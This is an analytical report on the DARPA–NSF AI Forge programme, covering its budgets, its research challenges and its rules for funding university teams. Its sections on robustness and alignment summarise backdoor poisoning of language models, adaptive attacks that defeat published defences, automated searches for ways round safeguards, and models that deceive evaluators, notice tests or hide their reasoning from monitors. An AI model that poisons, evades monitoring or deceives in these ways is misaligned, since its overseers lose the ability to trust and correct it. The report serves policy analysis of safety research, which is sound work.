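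The White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* in August 2026, with an appendix of technologies critical to national security. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* gave the AI entries in full. The list of about a dozen includes one entry for interpretability and control and another for adversarial robustness and AI security, alongside robotics, swarms and autonomous command. The strategy acknowledges that artificial general intelligence could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats", which is a broader reason for concern than the Action Plan gave.

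An official can cite any of these documents to justify funding interpretability, but could also use the same appendix to justify funding drone swarms instead. A strategic plan could have set out which questions each agency should take on and how much of the total effort to give them. This would have been useful because DARPA, NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy all have some claim to the subject.

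The hackathon may have been held in private, but that would have been an odd way to carry out a recommendation to seek out the best people in American universities. The hackathon was probably the cheapest of the three recommendations, and the only one that would have let outsiders test systems without waiting for a research programme to produce results. DARPA had already shown with the HACMS drone at DEF CON that such an event can be run in public. A hackathon on frontier models would have been harder to arrange because the companies would have had to agree to it.

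The plan as a whole has fared somewhat better. The Wilson Center found that by the end of August 2026 the government had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun work on another nine. It could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. It found the strongest progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document. The strategic plan is one of these, so its absence suggests that it was a low priority or that the agencies could not agree on it.

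### The budgets for AI research

The council's report gives the most comparable figures for AI research across the government. The bottom row includes the AI portion of research that agencies classify under other headings, such as robotics.

| AI research, in millions of dollars | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| NSF | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
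| All reporting agencies, including AI work under other headings | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The president's request for 2026 would have cut the DARPA and NSF lines by about a quarter each and the government-wide total by about a third. The request went to Congress on 2 May 2025, almost three months before the Action Plan, so it isn't evidence of how the White House acted on its own recommendations. The council notes that agencies usually spend more than they request on high-priority subjects. DARPA's computing research as a whole was due to grow from $1,363 million to $1,470 million, because a large increase for electronics outweighed the cut to AI.

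None of these figures shows how much the government spends on interpretability, control or robustness, because the council doesn't count them separately. A past programme, GARD, gives a rough idea of scale. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in 2024, equal to about 3% of DARPA's AI research funding that year.

NSF's figures depend heavily on what counts as AI funding. Under its own broader definition, NSF spent $636 million in 2024 and requested $655 million for 2026. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that July, also gives $655 million as the request for 2027. That is less than NSF had planned to spend in 2025, but AI would still do far better than most other subjects. NSF's total budget would fall from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, with AI making up about a sixth of the reduced budget.

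Such a cut would also affect interpretability researchers who apply to NSF outside AI Forge. NSF estimates that it would fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. Congress may well refuse, since it "soundly rejected" a nearly identical request for 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). By contrast, the White House asked for a large increase in the budget of CAISI, at NIST, to $27 million.

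### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission shows how the same administration treats an AI research programme it wants to move quickly. The mission uses AI for science, whereas AI Forge funds research on AI itself. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, four months after the Action Plan. The order directed the department to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one AI platform. It named Darío Gil as director and set a goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. That goal is more definite than the one interpretability received, although there is no agreed way to measure research productivity.

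The department published 26 scientific challenges in February 2026 and called for applications in March. In July it chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, under a call worth $293 million. If they received the whole sum, the average award would be just over $1 million. The University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team will speed up* (2026) describes one winning team's plan for a system that will analyse electron microscope data as experiments run. The team expects it to interpret the data more than 100 times faster, which should help find alloys that can withstand hotter jet engines.

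That single call was worth more than DARPA's entire AI research request for 2026. Requests for hardware are larger still. For 2027, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at Department of Energy laboratories, according to MeriTalk. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reported a $4.2 billion request for the Pentagon's AI infrastructure. That entire amount depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill.

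Interpretability research doesn't need sums this large, because it mostly requires skilled people, access to models and moderate computing power. $293 million would pay for two years of work in 29 research areas at $10 million each, the figure O'Brien and colleagues used in their survey.

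## What AI Forge asks researchers to solve

When DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge in June 2026, they published 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness. University teams that want funding have to address one of them. The list grew out of a workshop in January 2026, where DARPA and its partners met eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. They also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan.

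DARPA says the participants reached a consensus. It does not mention universities among them, although universities will do the research. The list is therefore good evidence of what the makers and military buyers of AI find difficult, but weaker evidence of which problems researchers could soon solve. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, consulted experts from universities, companies and nonprofits for its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). It also welcomes proposals that don't match any of the agenda's questions if they clearly advance the aim behind those questions.

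For each challenge, DARPA gives a driving question, some background and a general goal, but no numerical target. AI Forge teams will largely have to work out for themselves what counts as success, whereas GARD's teams knew what fraction of the lost accuracy they had to recover.

### The interpretability challenges

DARPA first asks for causal explanations that operators can test. Many current methods show only that a feature is correlated with a decision. For example, an internal feature for large wheels might be active whenever a model flags missile launchers in satellite photos. If suppressing the feature removes the flag, and activating it makes the model flag an ordinary lorry, the feature helps cause the decision. DARPA also wants to know how such a mechanism will behave under stress, such as when snow covers the wheels. It hopes researchers can apply the same methods to models trained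 on scientific data and extract ideas that people have not yet had.

Researchers at Anthropic have made progress on parts of this. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reported in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing the feature will change what the model does. This could save a lot of work, because a large model has too many features to test one by one.

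The tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey released in October 2026 identifies the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. An earlier version estimated how small changes in the model's internal activity would affect its later activity, then averaged these estimates over many positions in a text. Noisy estimates at some positions distorted the average. The new version groups similar patterns of activity, makes a separate estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Predicting how a model will fail in the field would still require much more than knowing which concepts it is using.

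Another challenge concerns failures that appear only after many steps, in systems whose internal workings the investigator can't see. Suppose a supply agent reads an outdated stock figure on Monday and sends fuel to the wrong depot on Friday. An investigator could rerun the week, changing one step each time, to see which change prevents the mistake. If the agent took 500 steps, this would take 500 reruns. If two steps together caused the mistake, there would be 124,750 pairs to try. The agent may also behave differently on each rerun even when nothing has changed. DARPA therefore wants tools that watch the agent continuously and keep records that nobody can dispute, as well as better ways to narrow down the cause.

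This kind of analysis is getting harder. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A military customer that sees only a model's outputs will have less evidence to work with in each new generation.

DARPA also wants software that produces explanations automatically, since experts can't analyse every decision by hand. After a drone turns back early, its operator may need to know whether it will do so again, while an engineer needs to know which sensor reading made it turn back. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, a step towards this kind of software. DARPA recognises that automated explanations may be fluent but false, and requires continuous checks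 on them. The XAI programme and the later chess study suggest that these checks can't consist of asking users whether the explanation was helpful.

The challenge on AI agents is to explain why a system took a whole sequence of actions. An agent sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory, and a mistake in any of these can affect the rest. A log shows that the supply agent ordered fuel but may not show that it did so because of a wrong note it had saved in its memory. One of DARPA's ideas is a set of behavioural "fingerprints" for common kinds of failure, which might also help trace odd behaviour back to a particular part of training.

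AI companies already investigate such failures. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use, and a separate assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic can find this out by looking inside its own models. DARPA wants methods that make such investigations routine.

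The last interpretability challenge is to check scientific results from AI systems, even when the systems surpass human experts' knowledge. DARPA wants each result to come with a package of evidence that identifies errors and combines the judgements of people and machines. A computer can check a formal proof or rerun a program, but confirming a proposed explanation in biology may take years of experiments, and experts may disagree about how to interpret them.

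In *Toward an Engineering of Science*, Ma (2026) argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to be a rough filter, and that AI has weakened this filter without making papers comparably easier to check. The organisers of *AI for Science*, a 2026 NeurIPS workshop, describe the same problem. In *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) of Google introduced an experimental system that builds a chain of evidence as it does research, along with an automated audit for papers written by AI. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* proposes that people check how a system breaks a claim into smaller pieces of evidence, and suggests experiments in mathematics and biology to test the idea.

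DARPA has its own use for such methods. GTRI, Georgia Tech's applied research institute, built a system called FARSCAPE for a DARPA project on assessing whether technical claims are feasible. Independent AI agents each evaluate part of a question, and the system gives its answer as a probability with reasons that people can check. If it assigns an 80% probability to each of 50 claims, about 40 should turn out to be feasible. Checking this requires building or testing what the claims describe. Agents with similar training may also agree because they share a mistake.

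### What counts as interpretability

DARPA defines interpretability as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans. It uses *operational interpretability* for methods that also suit particular users, work at scale and pass tests relevant to those users' missions. This covers the causal study of a model's internal features, an agent's action log and the audit of a biology paper.

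NIST, whose testing centre helped develop AI Forge, has used "interpretability" differently. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework defines *explainability* as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system works, and *interpretability* as the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. If a bank's model turns down a loan, explainability covers how the model computed the refusal, and interpretability covers what the refusal means to the bank or the applicant.

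Many AI researchers use the words almost the other way round. DARPA's XAI programme used "explainable" for systems that make sense to their users, while Sharkey and colleagues reviewed *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a network. An official following NIST's framework and a researcher at Anthropic could therefore agree to fund interpretability but expect different projects.

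AI Forge's definition is broad enough for both of them, which is reasonable for a programme whose users will often buy models they can't inspect and who care more about the next failure than about the theory. However, a team could win interpretability funding without looking inside a model, so spending under this heading will be a poor measure of the government's support for research on internal mechanisms. The challenge on AI-generated science fits least well, because someone can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it.

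Anthropic's change of direction, and a similar one at Google DeepMind described by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, have brought the companies' researchers closer to DARPA's practical emphasis. Anthropic's team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. But catching unspoken misbehaviour requires looking at the model's internal activity, which is an argument against relying too much on analysis from the outside.

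The change also complicates DARPA's promise to fund what the companies neglect, because the companies have cut back their work on understanding networks completely. Of the 15 challenges, only the one on causal explanations comes close to that goal, as it aims for a broadly applicable causal science of model behaviour. AI Forge therefore offers limited support to university teams that still want a complete account.

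### The control challenges

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. Its five control challenges span training to deployment and cover models that detect when they are uncertain and request help, reliable records of a system's components, limits on what agents can do, ways to correct an agent while it works, and tests that predict how it will perform in real use.

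### The robustness challenges

The US Army's Project Griffin illustrates the demand for this research. It would use AI agents to monitor the army's networks and respond to attacks automatically. An army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) worried that vulnerable agents would give attackers another way in.

DARPA's challenge on training data is based on the view that nobody can check everything in a dataset taken from the internet. DARPA notes that a very small, constant number of altered files can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 such documents made language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger, even though the larger models were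 trained on far more clean text.

DARPA therefore wants training methods that limit how much damage bad data can do. One known approach is to divide the data into, say, 100 groups, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. A single altered document can then affect only one vote. If the vote is 70 for "tank" and 30 for "bus", an attacker has to change 20 votes to produce a tie, so 19 altered documents can't change the answer. That guarantee would not hold against 250 documents spread across the groups. Training 100 large models is also extremely expensive, and each would learn from only 1% of the data. A useful solution would have to give a similar guarantee at a fraction of the cost. Given TrojAI's poor results on language models, limiting the damage is a sensible alternative to relying on detection.

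The next challenge is to defend systems against attackers who keep probing and learning, including AI attackers that make thousands of attempts per second. If a new defence raises the average number of attempts needed to break in from 100 to 10,000, it delays an attacker making 1,000 attempts per second by only about ten seconds. DARPA wants defences that detect probing and respond while it is happening, so that the attack keeps getting harder.

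Static defences for language models have done badly against such attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Automated attacks have since improved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal system that could find ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had met the goal, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. A defender can use such a system to test its defences before release, which GARD's teams could not do, but an attacker with enough money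 could presumably build one too.

DARPA wants methods of coordination that still work when an enemy has taken over some of the agents in a group. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that machines exchanging ordinary messages can reach agreement if fewer than a third of them are sending false ones, so a group of ten drones could tolerate three compromised members. But this assumes that an enemy can't easily take over the other seven. If all ten run the same AI model, a message that manipulates one may manipulate them all. Mixing different models would help, but would require more testing and maintenance. DICE, a separate DARPA programme on decentralised AI, draws on control theory, mathematical proof and game theory and may supply some of the methods. DARPA's stated goal for AI Forge is a group of agents whose design makes it impossible to manipulate them into catastrophic failure,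 which, judging by GARD, is too much to expect.

Some AI systems keep learning while in use, which gives attackers another chance to corrupt them. If a radar system updates itself every day, an enemy could slightly alter the signals from its aircraft each day until the system learned to treat them as friendly. DARPA asks for ways to tell such an attack from ordinary change, and to make the system forget the bad data without retraining it from scratch. Detecting the attack is difficult because a patient attacker can keep each change within the normal range. Removing the bad data's influence is also difficult, and TrojAI's repairs came with no guarantee.

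The robustness list ends with measurement. DARPA wants agreed categories of attack, measures of performance against adaptive attackers, and tests that officials could rely on when deciding whether to approve a system. Some work on this has started. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's $3.7 million contract to lead testing for DARPA's AIQ programme. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data. Keeping the data secret makes it hard for developers to train on the test, but it doesn't provide the capable attackers that a robustness test also needs.

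### The second list

DARPA promised to update the challenges every six months, and a second list appeared in autumn 2026. It has nine challenges in four research areas, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs AI Forge's website. The new area is AI assurance. The table's last column gives the nearest matches on the June list, based on the titles and the question that introduces each area.

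| Research area | Challenge on the second list | Nearest subjects in June |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure | Causal explanations, long-horizon failures |
| Interpretability | Establish causal accountability | Causal explanations, tracing agents' actions |
| Control | Enforce authorised bounds | Limits on agents, correction at runtime |
| Control | Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Models that recognise uncertainty |
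| Control | Control autonomous R&D and experimentation | Limits on agents, in part |
| Robustness | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Adaptive attackers, groups of agents |
| Robustness | Sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Compromised data, continual learning, in part |
| Assurance | Verify scientific outputs of AI systems that exceed human expertise | AI-generated science |
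| Assurance | Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Predictive evaluation, robustness benchmarks |

Moving AI-generated science from interpretability to assurance makes the categories clearer. Interpretability now covers detecting failures early enough to act, finding their causes and correcting them. These aims are very close to the priorities Lindsey described in December for Anthropic's team. The government and a leading company have therefore converged on the practical side of interpretability, where the argument that industry neglects the work is weakest.

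Assurance puts the evaluation problems in their own area and adds the question of how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission. A test result may be worthless three months later if the model, its tools or the enemy's methods have changed. Autonomous research is also more prominent, with its own challenge. In June, an AI scientist that behaved dangerously was one example under the challenge on limiting agents' actions.

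Automated explanations, records of a system's components and continual learning no longer appear in the titles, though they may still be part of the broader challenges. Cutting the list from 15 to nine may help the agencies compare projects and combine their results. But frequent revision is a drawback for universities, because a doctoral student needs several years to finish a project. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* says unsuccessful teams may try again with revised ideas if these fit the list current at the time.

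### What the defence framing adds and leaves out

A programme run for the military has some advantages for this research. Its users face adversaries who will devise new attacks, so they can't define robustness as doing well against past ones. They also have to approve systems before using them, which creates demand for evidence that a company might otherwise have little reason to collect. Matthew Marge, the programme manager, argued in DARPA's announcement that some research needs both the scale of a frontier company and the patience of a university, so it is hard to do in either alone.

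Some people in AI safety also support the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, called the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. This argument is strong because the armed forces will use AI agents whether or not anyone has solved the alignment problem, and alignment methods can only protect people if they are adopted. AI Forge also expects teams to release their results under open licences, so a hospital or a rival laboratory could use them.

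The disadvantage is that defence bodies have most of the influence over what counts as a problem. Of the 13 government sponsors GovSignals lists, only NSF and CAISI are civilian. The others include the army, navy and air force, Cyber Command and the intelligence community. NSF could have brought in the concerns of hospitals, courts or schools, but its description of the programme's aims matches DARPA's almost word for word. Erwin Gianchandani, the NSF official responsible for technology partnerships, said AI Forge would connect researchers with uses identified by the intelligence community and ultimately benefit all Americans.

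The effect on the June list is clearest in continual learning. DARPA states that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and that researchers should therefore work on making it secure. A safety researcher might first ask whether a weapon system should change its own behaviour after its final test. There may be good military reasons to accept that risk, since an enemy also changes its methods. But DARPA has already decided this, and a team that disagrees can propose only better security under this challenge.

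Two of the control challenges similarly call for safeguards that don't make the system worse at its mission. This requirement is useful up to a point, because operators will switch off a safeguard that stops them from working. Some safeguards are worth having even though they slow a system down, and DARPA partly allows for this by suggesting that only high-stakes actions should wait for approval. DARPA doesn't say how much performance an operator should be willing to lose.

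Several subjects from the 2025 proposals are missing from the June list. It has no challenges on preventing model theft or on secure AI hardware, both of which IAPS had wanted DARPA to fund. It also has none on forecasting which abilities new models will have, the top-ranked area in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. For groups of agents, the list concentrates on attackers who take control of some agents and leaves out harm from ordinary interactions between them, which O'Brien had hoped DARPA would cover.

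### Alignment problems and the operator's intent

Even so, the June list covers more of the alignment problem than the Action Plan's short passage. DARPA discusses goals that developers specify badly and goals that models learn incorrectly. It wants to contain agents whose learned goals differ from those of their operators, and to test for deception.

Suppose an agent plans routes for supply convoys. If its developers reward it for the number of deliveries, they have specified the wrong goal, and it may split one load into ten. If they correctly reward it for avoiding mines, but every mine in training lay on a paved road, it may learn to avoid paved roads instead. In a new country, it will then skilfully keep convoys off paved roads and send them along mined tracks.

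The convoy's second failure is what alignment researchers usually call *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but serve the wrong goal. DARPA uses the term for a learned capability that works in training and then fails catastrophically somewhere new, which describes an incompetent agent. The difference affects testing, because an evaluator who looks for falling competence may miss an agent that is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, such as avoiding paved roads.

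DARPA's proposals are stronger on models that recognise tests. It proposes evaluations that keep changing, introduce sudden disruptions and estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance. A capable model might still notice that it is being tested. The research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Neel Nanda cited in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* suggests it would also help to look inside the model for signs that it thinks it is being tested.

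All of this research needs a standard for correct behaviour, and DARPA uses intent. It defines control in terms of *human* intent, but the challenges mostly refer to the *operator's* intent. There are good reasons to choose the operator. Armed forces hold commanders responsible for what happens under their command, which becomes difficult if the AI follows some other idea of what is right. An evaluator can also ask an operator what she wanted and compare it with what the system did, which nobody can do for humanity's values.

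An operator's intent is often incomplete. An operator who asks for the fastest route, for example, has probably not thought about the refugees on it. A good system would infer that she would object to that route, or stop and ask her. DARPA wants systems to ask when the stakes are high, but it also wants systems that act faster than people can supervise them. In those cases, someone has to anticipate the important questions before the mission begins, and the system has to guess the answers to the rest.

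An operator may also intend something wrong. If she orders an attack on the refugees, a system that follows her intent perfectly will carry it out, and better control research will make it do so more reliably. None of the 15 challenges covers how a system should respond to an unlawful order, or how to protect people outside the chain of command from a system that works exactly as its operator wishes. Law, training and military discipline exist partly to protect those people, but they were designed for soldiers who can refuse orders, and replacing soldiers with obedient software removes that check.

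The operator's intent is therefore a reasonable target for the first generation of research on reliability, but it does not adequately define safe behaviour. The second list may offer a way to improve on that definition, because its control challenges refer to "authorized bounds" and effective authority over agents. An operator may intend something she has no authority to order, and a system that enforced the limits of her authority could refuse such orders. For that to happen, DARPA and its partners would have to count the laws of war among the bounds and ask researchers to test whether an agent keeps to them when its operator tells it not to.

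## How AI Forge chooses, pays and manages its researchers

DARPA and NSF want universities to work on the AI Forge challenges in projects of up to a year, which they call Project Ventures. Frontier AI companies are meant to supply models and advice, but they can't lead projects. The first round of applications has closed, but the agencies appear not to have announced any winners by early December 2026, so the programme's rules are still the best evidence of how it will work.

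### The response from universities

DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) gave universities three weeks in June to describe their expertise, facilities and interest in each research area. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, authorised by a senior official. The research office at the University of Colorado Boulder, for example, asked people across the campus to contribute to the university's response (*NSF-DARPA Request for Information*).

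DARPA also asked each university whether it had ever finalised a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of winning the work and, if not, which terms usually caused the delay. The question was sensible because the programme's projects last one year and their subject changes every few months.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses, and GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions. They range from MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon to the University of Central Arkansas and the military academy at West Point. Stanford, Princeton and the University of Washington are not on the list, though their researchers can still join a team led by another university.

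DARPA took the response as proof of urgent national demand for the programme. Some of that demand was probably for research money of any kind, since the White House was proposing to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Universities also committed themselves to very little by responding.

### From a five-page abstract to a demonstration

Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, on a single challenge, so a professor who wants to study, for example, which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions must first persuade her own university. She may send the abstract herself, but the university's administration has to sign a letter of endorsement. If a colleague also applies, reviewers will read only the first valid abstract to arrive.

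This limit keeps the reviewing manageable. Abstracts from all 129 universities would total at most 645 pages, whereas without a limit a few large universities could each send dozens of abstracts. The limit also gives smaller universities a better chance. The drawback is that administrators at a university such as Carnegie Mellon may have to choose between a strong interpretability project and a strong robustness project, often knowing less about either than the programme's reviewers do. Researchers on the losing team can still join any number of abstracts from other universities as co-leaders.

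The professor's abstract can be up to five pages long, plus attachments such as CVs, a cost estimate and a list of any existing intellectual property the project would use. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the programme, passes the abstract to the AI Forge Governing Council. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day, where the professor or one of her co-leaders presents the project in person or by video. Her university normally pays for the trip, whether or not she wins.

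The council then picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university. Each team has twelve months to do the research and then demonstrates the results to the council.

DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. If every university on the list applied and six won, about one in 21 would succeed. Most losing teams will have written a five-page abstract instead of a full proposal, which makes these odds more tolerable.

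### Who makes the decisions

At DARPA, a body called the Tech Council approves the money for new programmes (DARPA, 2024). A programme's manager then traditionally has a great deal of power over who gets that money, but AI Forge spreads this power more widely.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Matthew Marge, DARPA's programme manager | Designed the programme and represents DARPA to applicants |
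| Governing Council, with DARPA as lead and NSF as co-lead | Chooses the teams for Pitch Day, picks the winners and sees the final demonstrations |
| Riverside Research | Publishes the call, tells teams the results, negotiates subcontracts and approves any partners a team wants to pay |
| GovSignals | Runs the website and the software for applications, reviews and project records |
| Frontier AI companies | Sit on a scientific advisory board and supply credits for using their models |
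| National Security Advisory Board | Supplies problems and examples of use from defence and intelligence agencies |

The descriptions of the council and the two advisory boards draw on *Frontier AI for National Security*, a talk Marge (2026) gave to a conference of dialogue researchers in August. Since DARPA leads the council and Marge designed the programme, he probably has a lot of influence over its choices. But he has to reach decisions with NSF, whereas Kathleen Fisher could pick the teams for HACMS largely on her own judgement, subject to her office's approval.

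A council is less likely to fund one person's favourite theory, and agencies that help to choose a project may be more willing to use its results. But a council may also be more cautious. A former DARPA manager would say that committees would often reject the most valuable projects, and NSF recently introduced its Golden Tickets to address this problem.

Riverside Research makes some real decisions, although its role looks clerical. The nonprofit must approve a university's request to pay an outside specialist, and its negotiators can delay a project that the council has already selected. Using Riverside Research means DARPA doesn't have to negotiate separately with every university. GovSignals has the least discretion, because its software handles the evaluation but the council chooses the projects.

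AI Forge differs most from the usual DARPA model in how it manages projects after the award. GovSignals lists no step between the award and the demonstration, such as a midpoint review where someone might stop a failing project or move its money to a better one. Marge may well do some of this informally, and a subcontract can include terms for it. But a one-year project leaves little time to notice that an approach is failing, agree on a new one and change the contract. The council's main chance to drop weak work will probably come when it chooses the next set of projects.

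The final demonstration is also a weaker test than the ones IARPA arranged for TrojAI, where NIST ran every detector on models the detector's developers had never seen. A team that prepares its own demonstration will show the council what works. Marge's plan includes shared infrastructure for testing and evaluation, and the council would learn much more if someone outside each team used it to test the team's software on new cases.

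DARPA says the programme will be a success if it produces new techniques and a lasting partnership with shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. Good benchmarks would be valuable in themselves, as GARD's were. A lasting partnership is a much weaker measure of success, because agencies and companies can keep meeting for years without making any model safer.

### What $1.5 million buys

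DARPA said in June that projects would receive between $750,000 and $3 million, or more. The first call set a limit of $1.5 million, including labour and overhead. A lower limit lets the council fund more teams with the same money, which is reasonable in a first round, when nobody knows which universities will do well.

This budget assumes a university wins the full amount. The salaries and rates are illustrative round numbers, but GovSignals lists every type of cost in the budget as allowable.

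| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three professors | One-fifth of a $200,000 salary each, plus 30% for benefits | $156,000 |
| Five postdoctoral researchers | $80,000 each, plus 30% for benefits | $520,000 |
| Four doctoral students | Stipends of $45,000 each | $180,000 |
| Travel | | $19,000 |
| Overhead | 60% of the items above | $525,000 |
| Tuition for the students | $25,000 each, with no overhead | $100,000 |
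| **Total** | | **$1,500,000** |

This funding pays for twelve people. The professors work on the project one day a week, which is the minimum for the lead researcher, and doctoral students typically spend about half their time on funded research, so the team is equivalent to about 7.6 full-time people. Funding of $750,000 would pay for a team about half that size.

Overhead, such as buildings and administration, takes 35% of the money and makes experienced engineers very expensive. Hiring one from industry on a salary of $300,000 a year would cost the team $624,000 with benefits and overhead, almost as much as four postdocs. The cap therefore favours projects that need clever ideas and a few good experiments over those that need a lot of polished software. Operators who want usable tools will probably have to wait for someone else to build them.

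If the council awarded six $1.5 million projects in a year, the total would be $9 million. That is close to the $10 million the Pentagon requested for GARD in 2024, but it would have to fund work on interpretability, control and, from the second cycle, assurance, as well as robustness.

### Computing and access to models

Computing costs don't count towards the cap. Teams estimate what they need in cloud computing and model credits, with no fixed limit per project. This is one of the programme's best rules, because under a single cap the imaginary team would have to give up two of its five postdocs to pay for about $333,000 of computing, and many teams would choose a smaller model instead. But teams have little reason to economise, so the reviewers have to judge whether each estimate is realistic.

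Credits will help some projects more than others. They normally let a researcher send inputs to a company's model and read the outputs. That is enough to study how an agent fails over a long task, or to attack a chatbot if the company permits it. A researcher studying the model's mechanisms needs to read and change its internal activity, which ordinary access doesn't allow.

A researcher could run an openly released model in the cloud and study its internals. That may be enough to develop a method, but it won't show whether the method works on AI companies' best models. DARPA promises access to "frontier-scale compute and models" but doesn't say how deep that access will go. For the interpretability projects, the depth of access matters more than the difference between $1.5 million and $3 million.

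DARPA also hasn't named the companies. Eight attended the workshop in January 2026, but the June request for information refers to their "future participation" in the programme, so attending did not amount to joining. Marge said in an August talk that the companies have a place on the scientific advisory board, but did not name any.

The programme's published documents don't show whether the Department of War's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models has affected researchers' access. If Anthropic is not taking part, AI Forge has lost the company behind much of the recent interpretability research. Universities deserve to know which models they can use before they design an experiment around one, and DARPA could tell them without revealing anything sensitive.

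DARPA tells companies that taking part can give them credibility in national security and help them shape how AI systems are verified. They also get to work with university researchers on what DARPA calls pre-competitive problems, which rivals can solve together because the answers don't give any one of them a better product. Marge's diagram also includes early software releases, intellectual property, a pool of talent and clearances for secure facilities, most of which seem to be benefits for the companies.

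These are reasonable inducements, but the companies' role in shaping verification has drawbacks as well as benefits for everyone else. The companies advise the programme, supply the models and may later sell systems that officials assess with the programme's tests. A team might hesitate to publish an embarrassing weakness in a model whose developer gives it credits. The government could reduce this risk by holding a common pool of credits, so that no company decides which project gets them, and by guaranteeing teams the right to publish.

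### Who may take part

Only universities and military academies in the United States can lead a project. In his talk, Marge said that universities have a broader research focus than the companies but far less computing power. Universities also train new researchers, which matters if a lack of people limits the field more than a lack of money does.

Frontier companies can afford to do the research themselves, which is a strong reason not to pay them to lead projects, but this reason doesn't apply to small companies and independent nonprofits. Charles River Analytics, a company, ran the XAI programme's impressive StarCraft study, and SRI International, a nonprofit, developed some of TrojAI's best repair methods. Neither would be eligible to lead an AI Forge project, and nor would Redwood Research, the nonprofit whose researchers introduced the narrower meaning of "AI control" that many safety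 researchers use.

Nonprofits and small companies may be able to join as subcontractors or consultants if a university invites them and Riverside Research agrees. This is better than excluding them, but it puts the people with the idea in a junior position. It could also cost more, since both organisations may charge overhead. A simple rule about who can apply makes a fast programme easier to run, but DARPA could have kept most of that benefit while reserving a few places in each cycle for nonprofits and small companies.

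National laboratories can't take part, even as subcontractors. The ban also covers federally funded research centres and university-affiliated research centres, which are laboratories with long-term government contracts. Johns Hopkins APL, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories, the three organisations that helped NIST to test TrojAI's detectors, all fall into these categories.

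These laboratories already have other ways to get government money, and keeping them out of the competition leaves them free to act as independent testers. But in June DARPA had asked universities to name any university-affiliated research centres that could help them with large-scale computing. Universities that had planned to work with one of these centres had to find another partner.

In the first cycle, a project's lead researcher and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. DARPA had expected in June to require this of all key researchers. Under the looser rule, a scientist on an H-1B work visa can be a project's technical lead as long as she isn't formally its lead researcher or a co-leader. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must still complete a separate form, provide two identity documents and get government approval before taking part in the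 pitch stage.

Keeping knowledge from rival governments, the usual reason for such restrictions, is a weak justification here because the projects have to qualify as fundamental research, which scientists normally publish, and DARPA wants the software released openly. The restriction makes more sense as a way to limit access to people and data, since Marge's plan includes data relevant to military operations and project leaders will meet officials who describe vulnerabilities in their systems. DARPA could restrict access to those meetings and datasets without restricting who leads the research.

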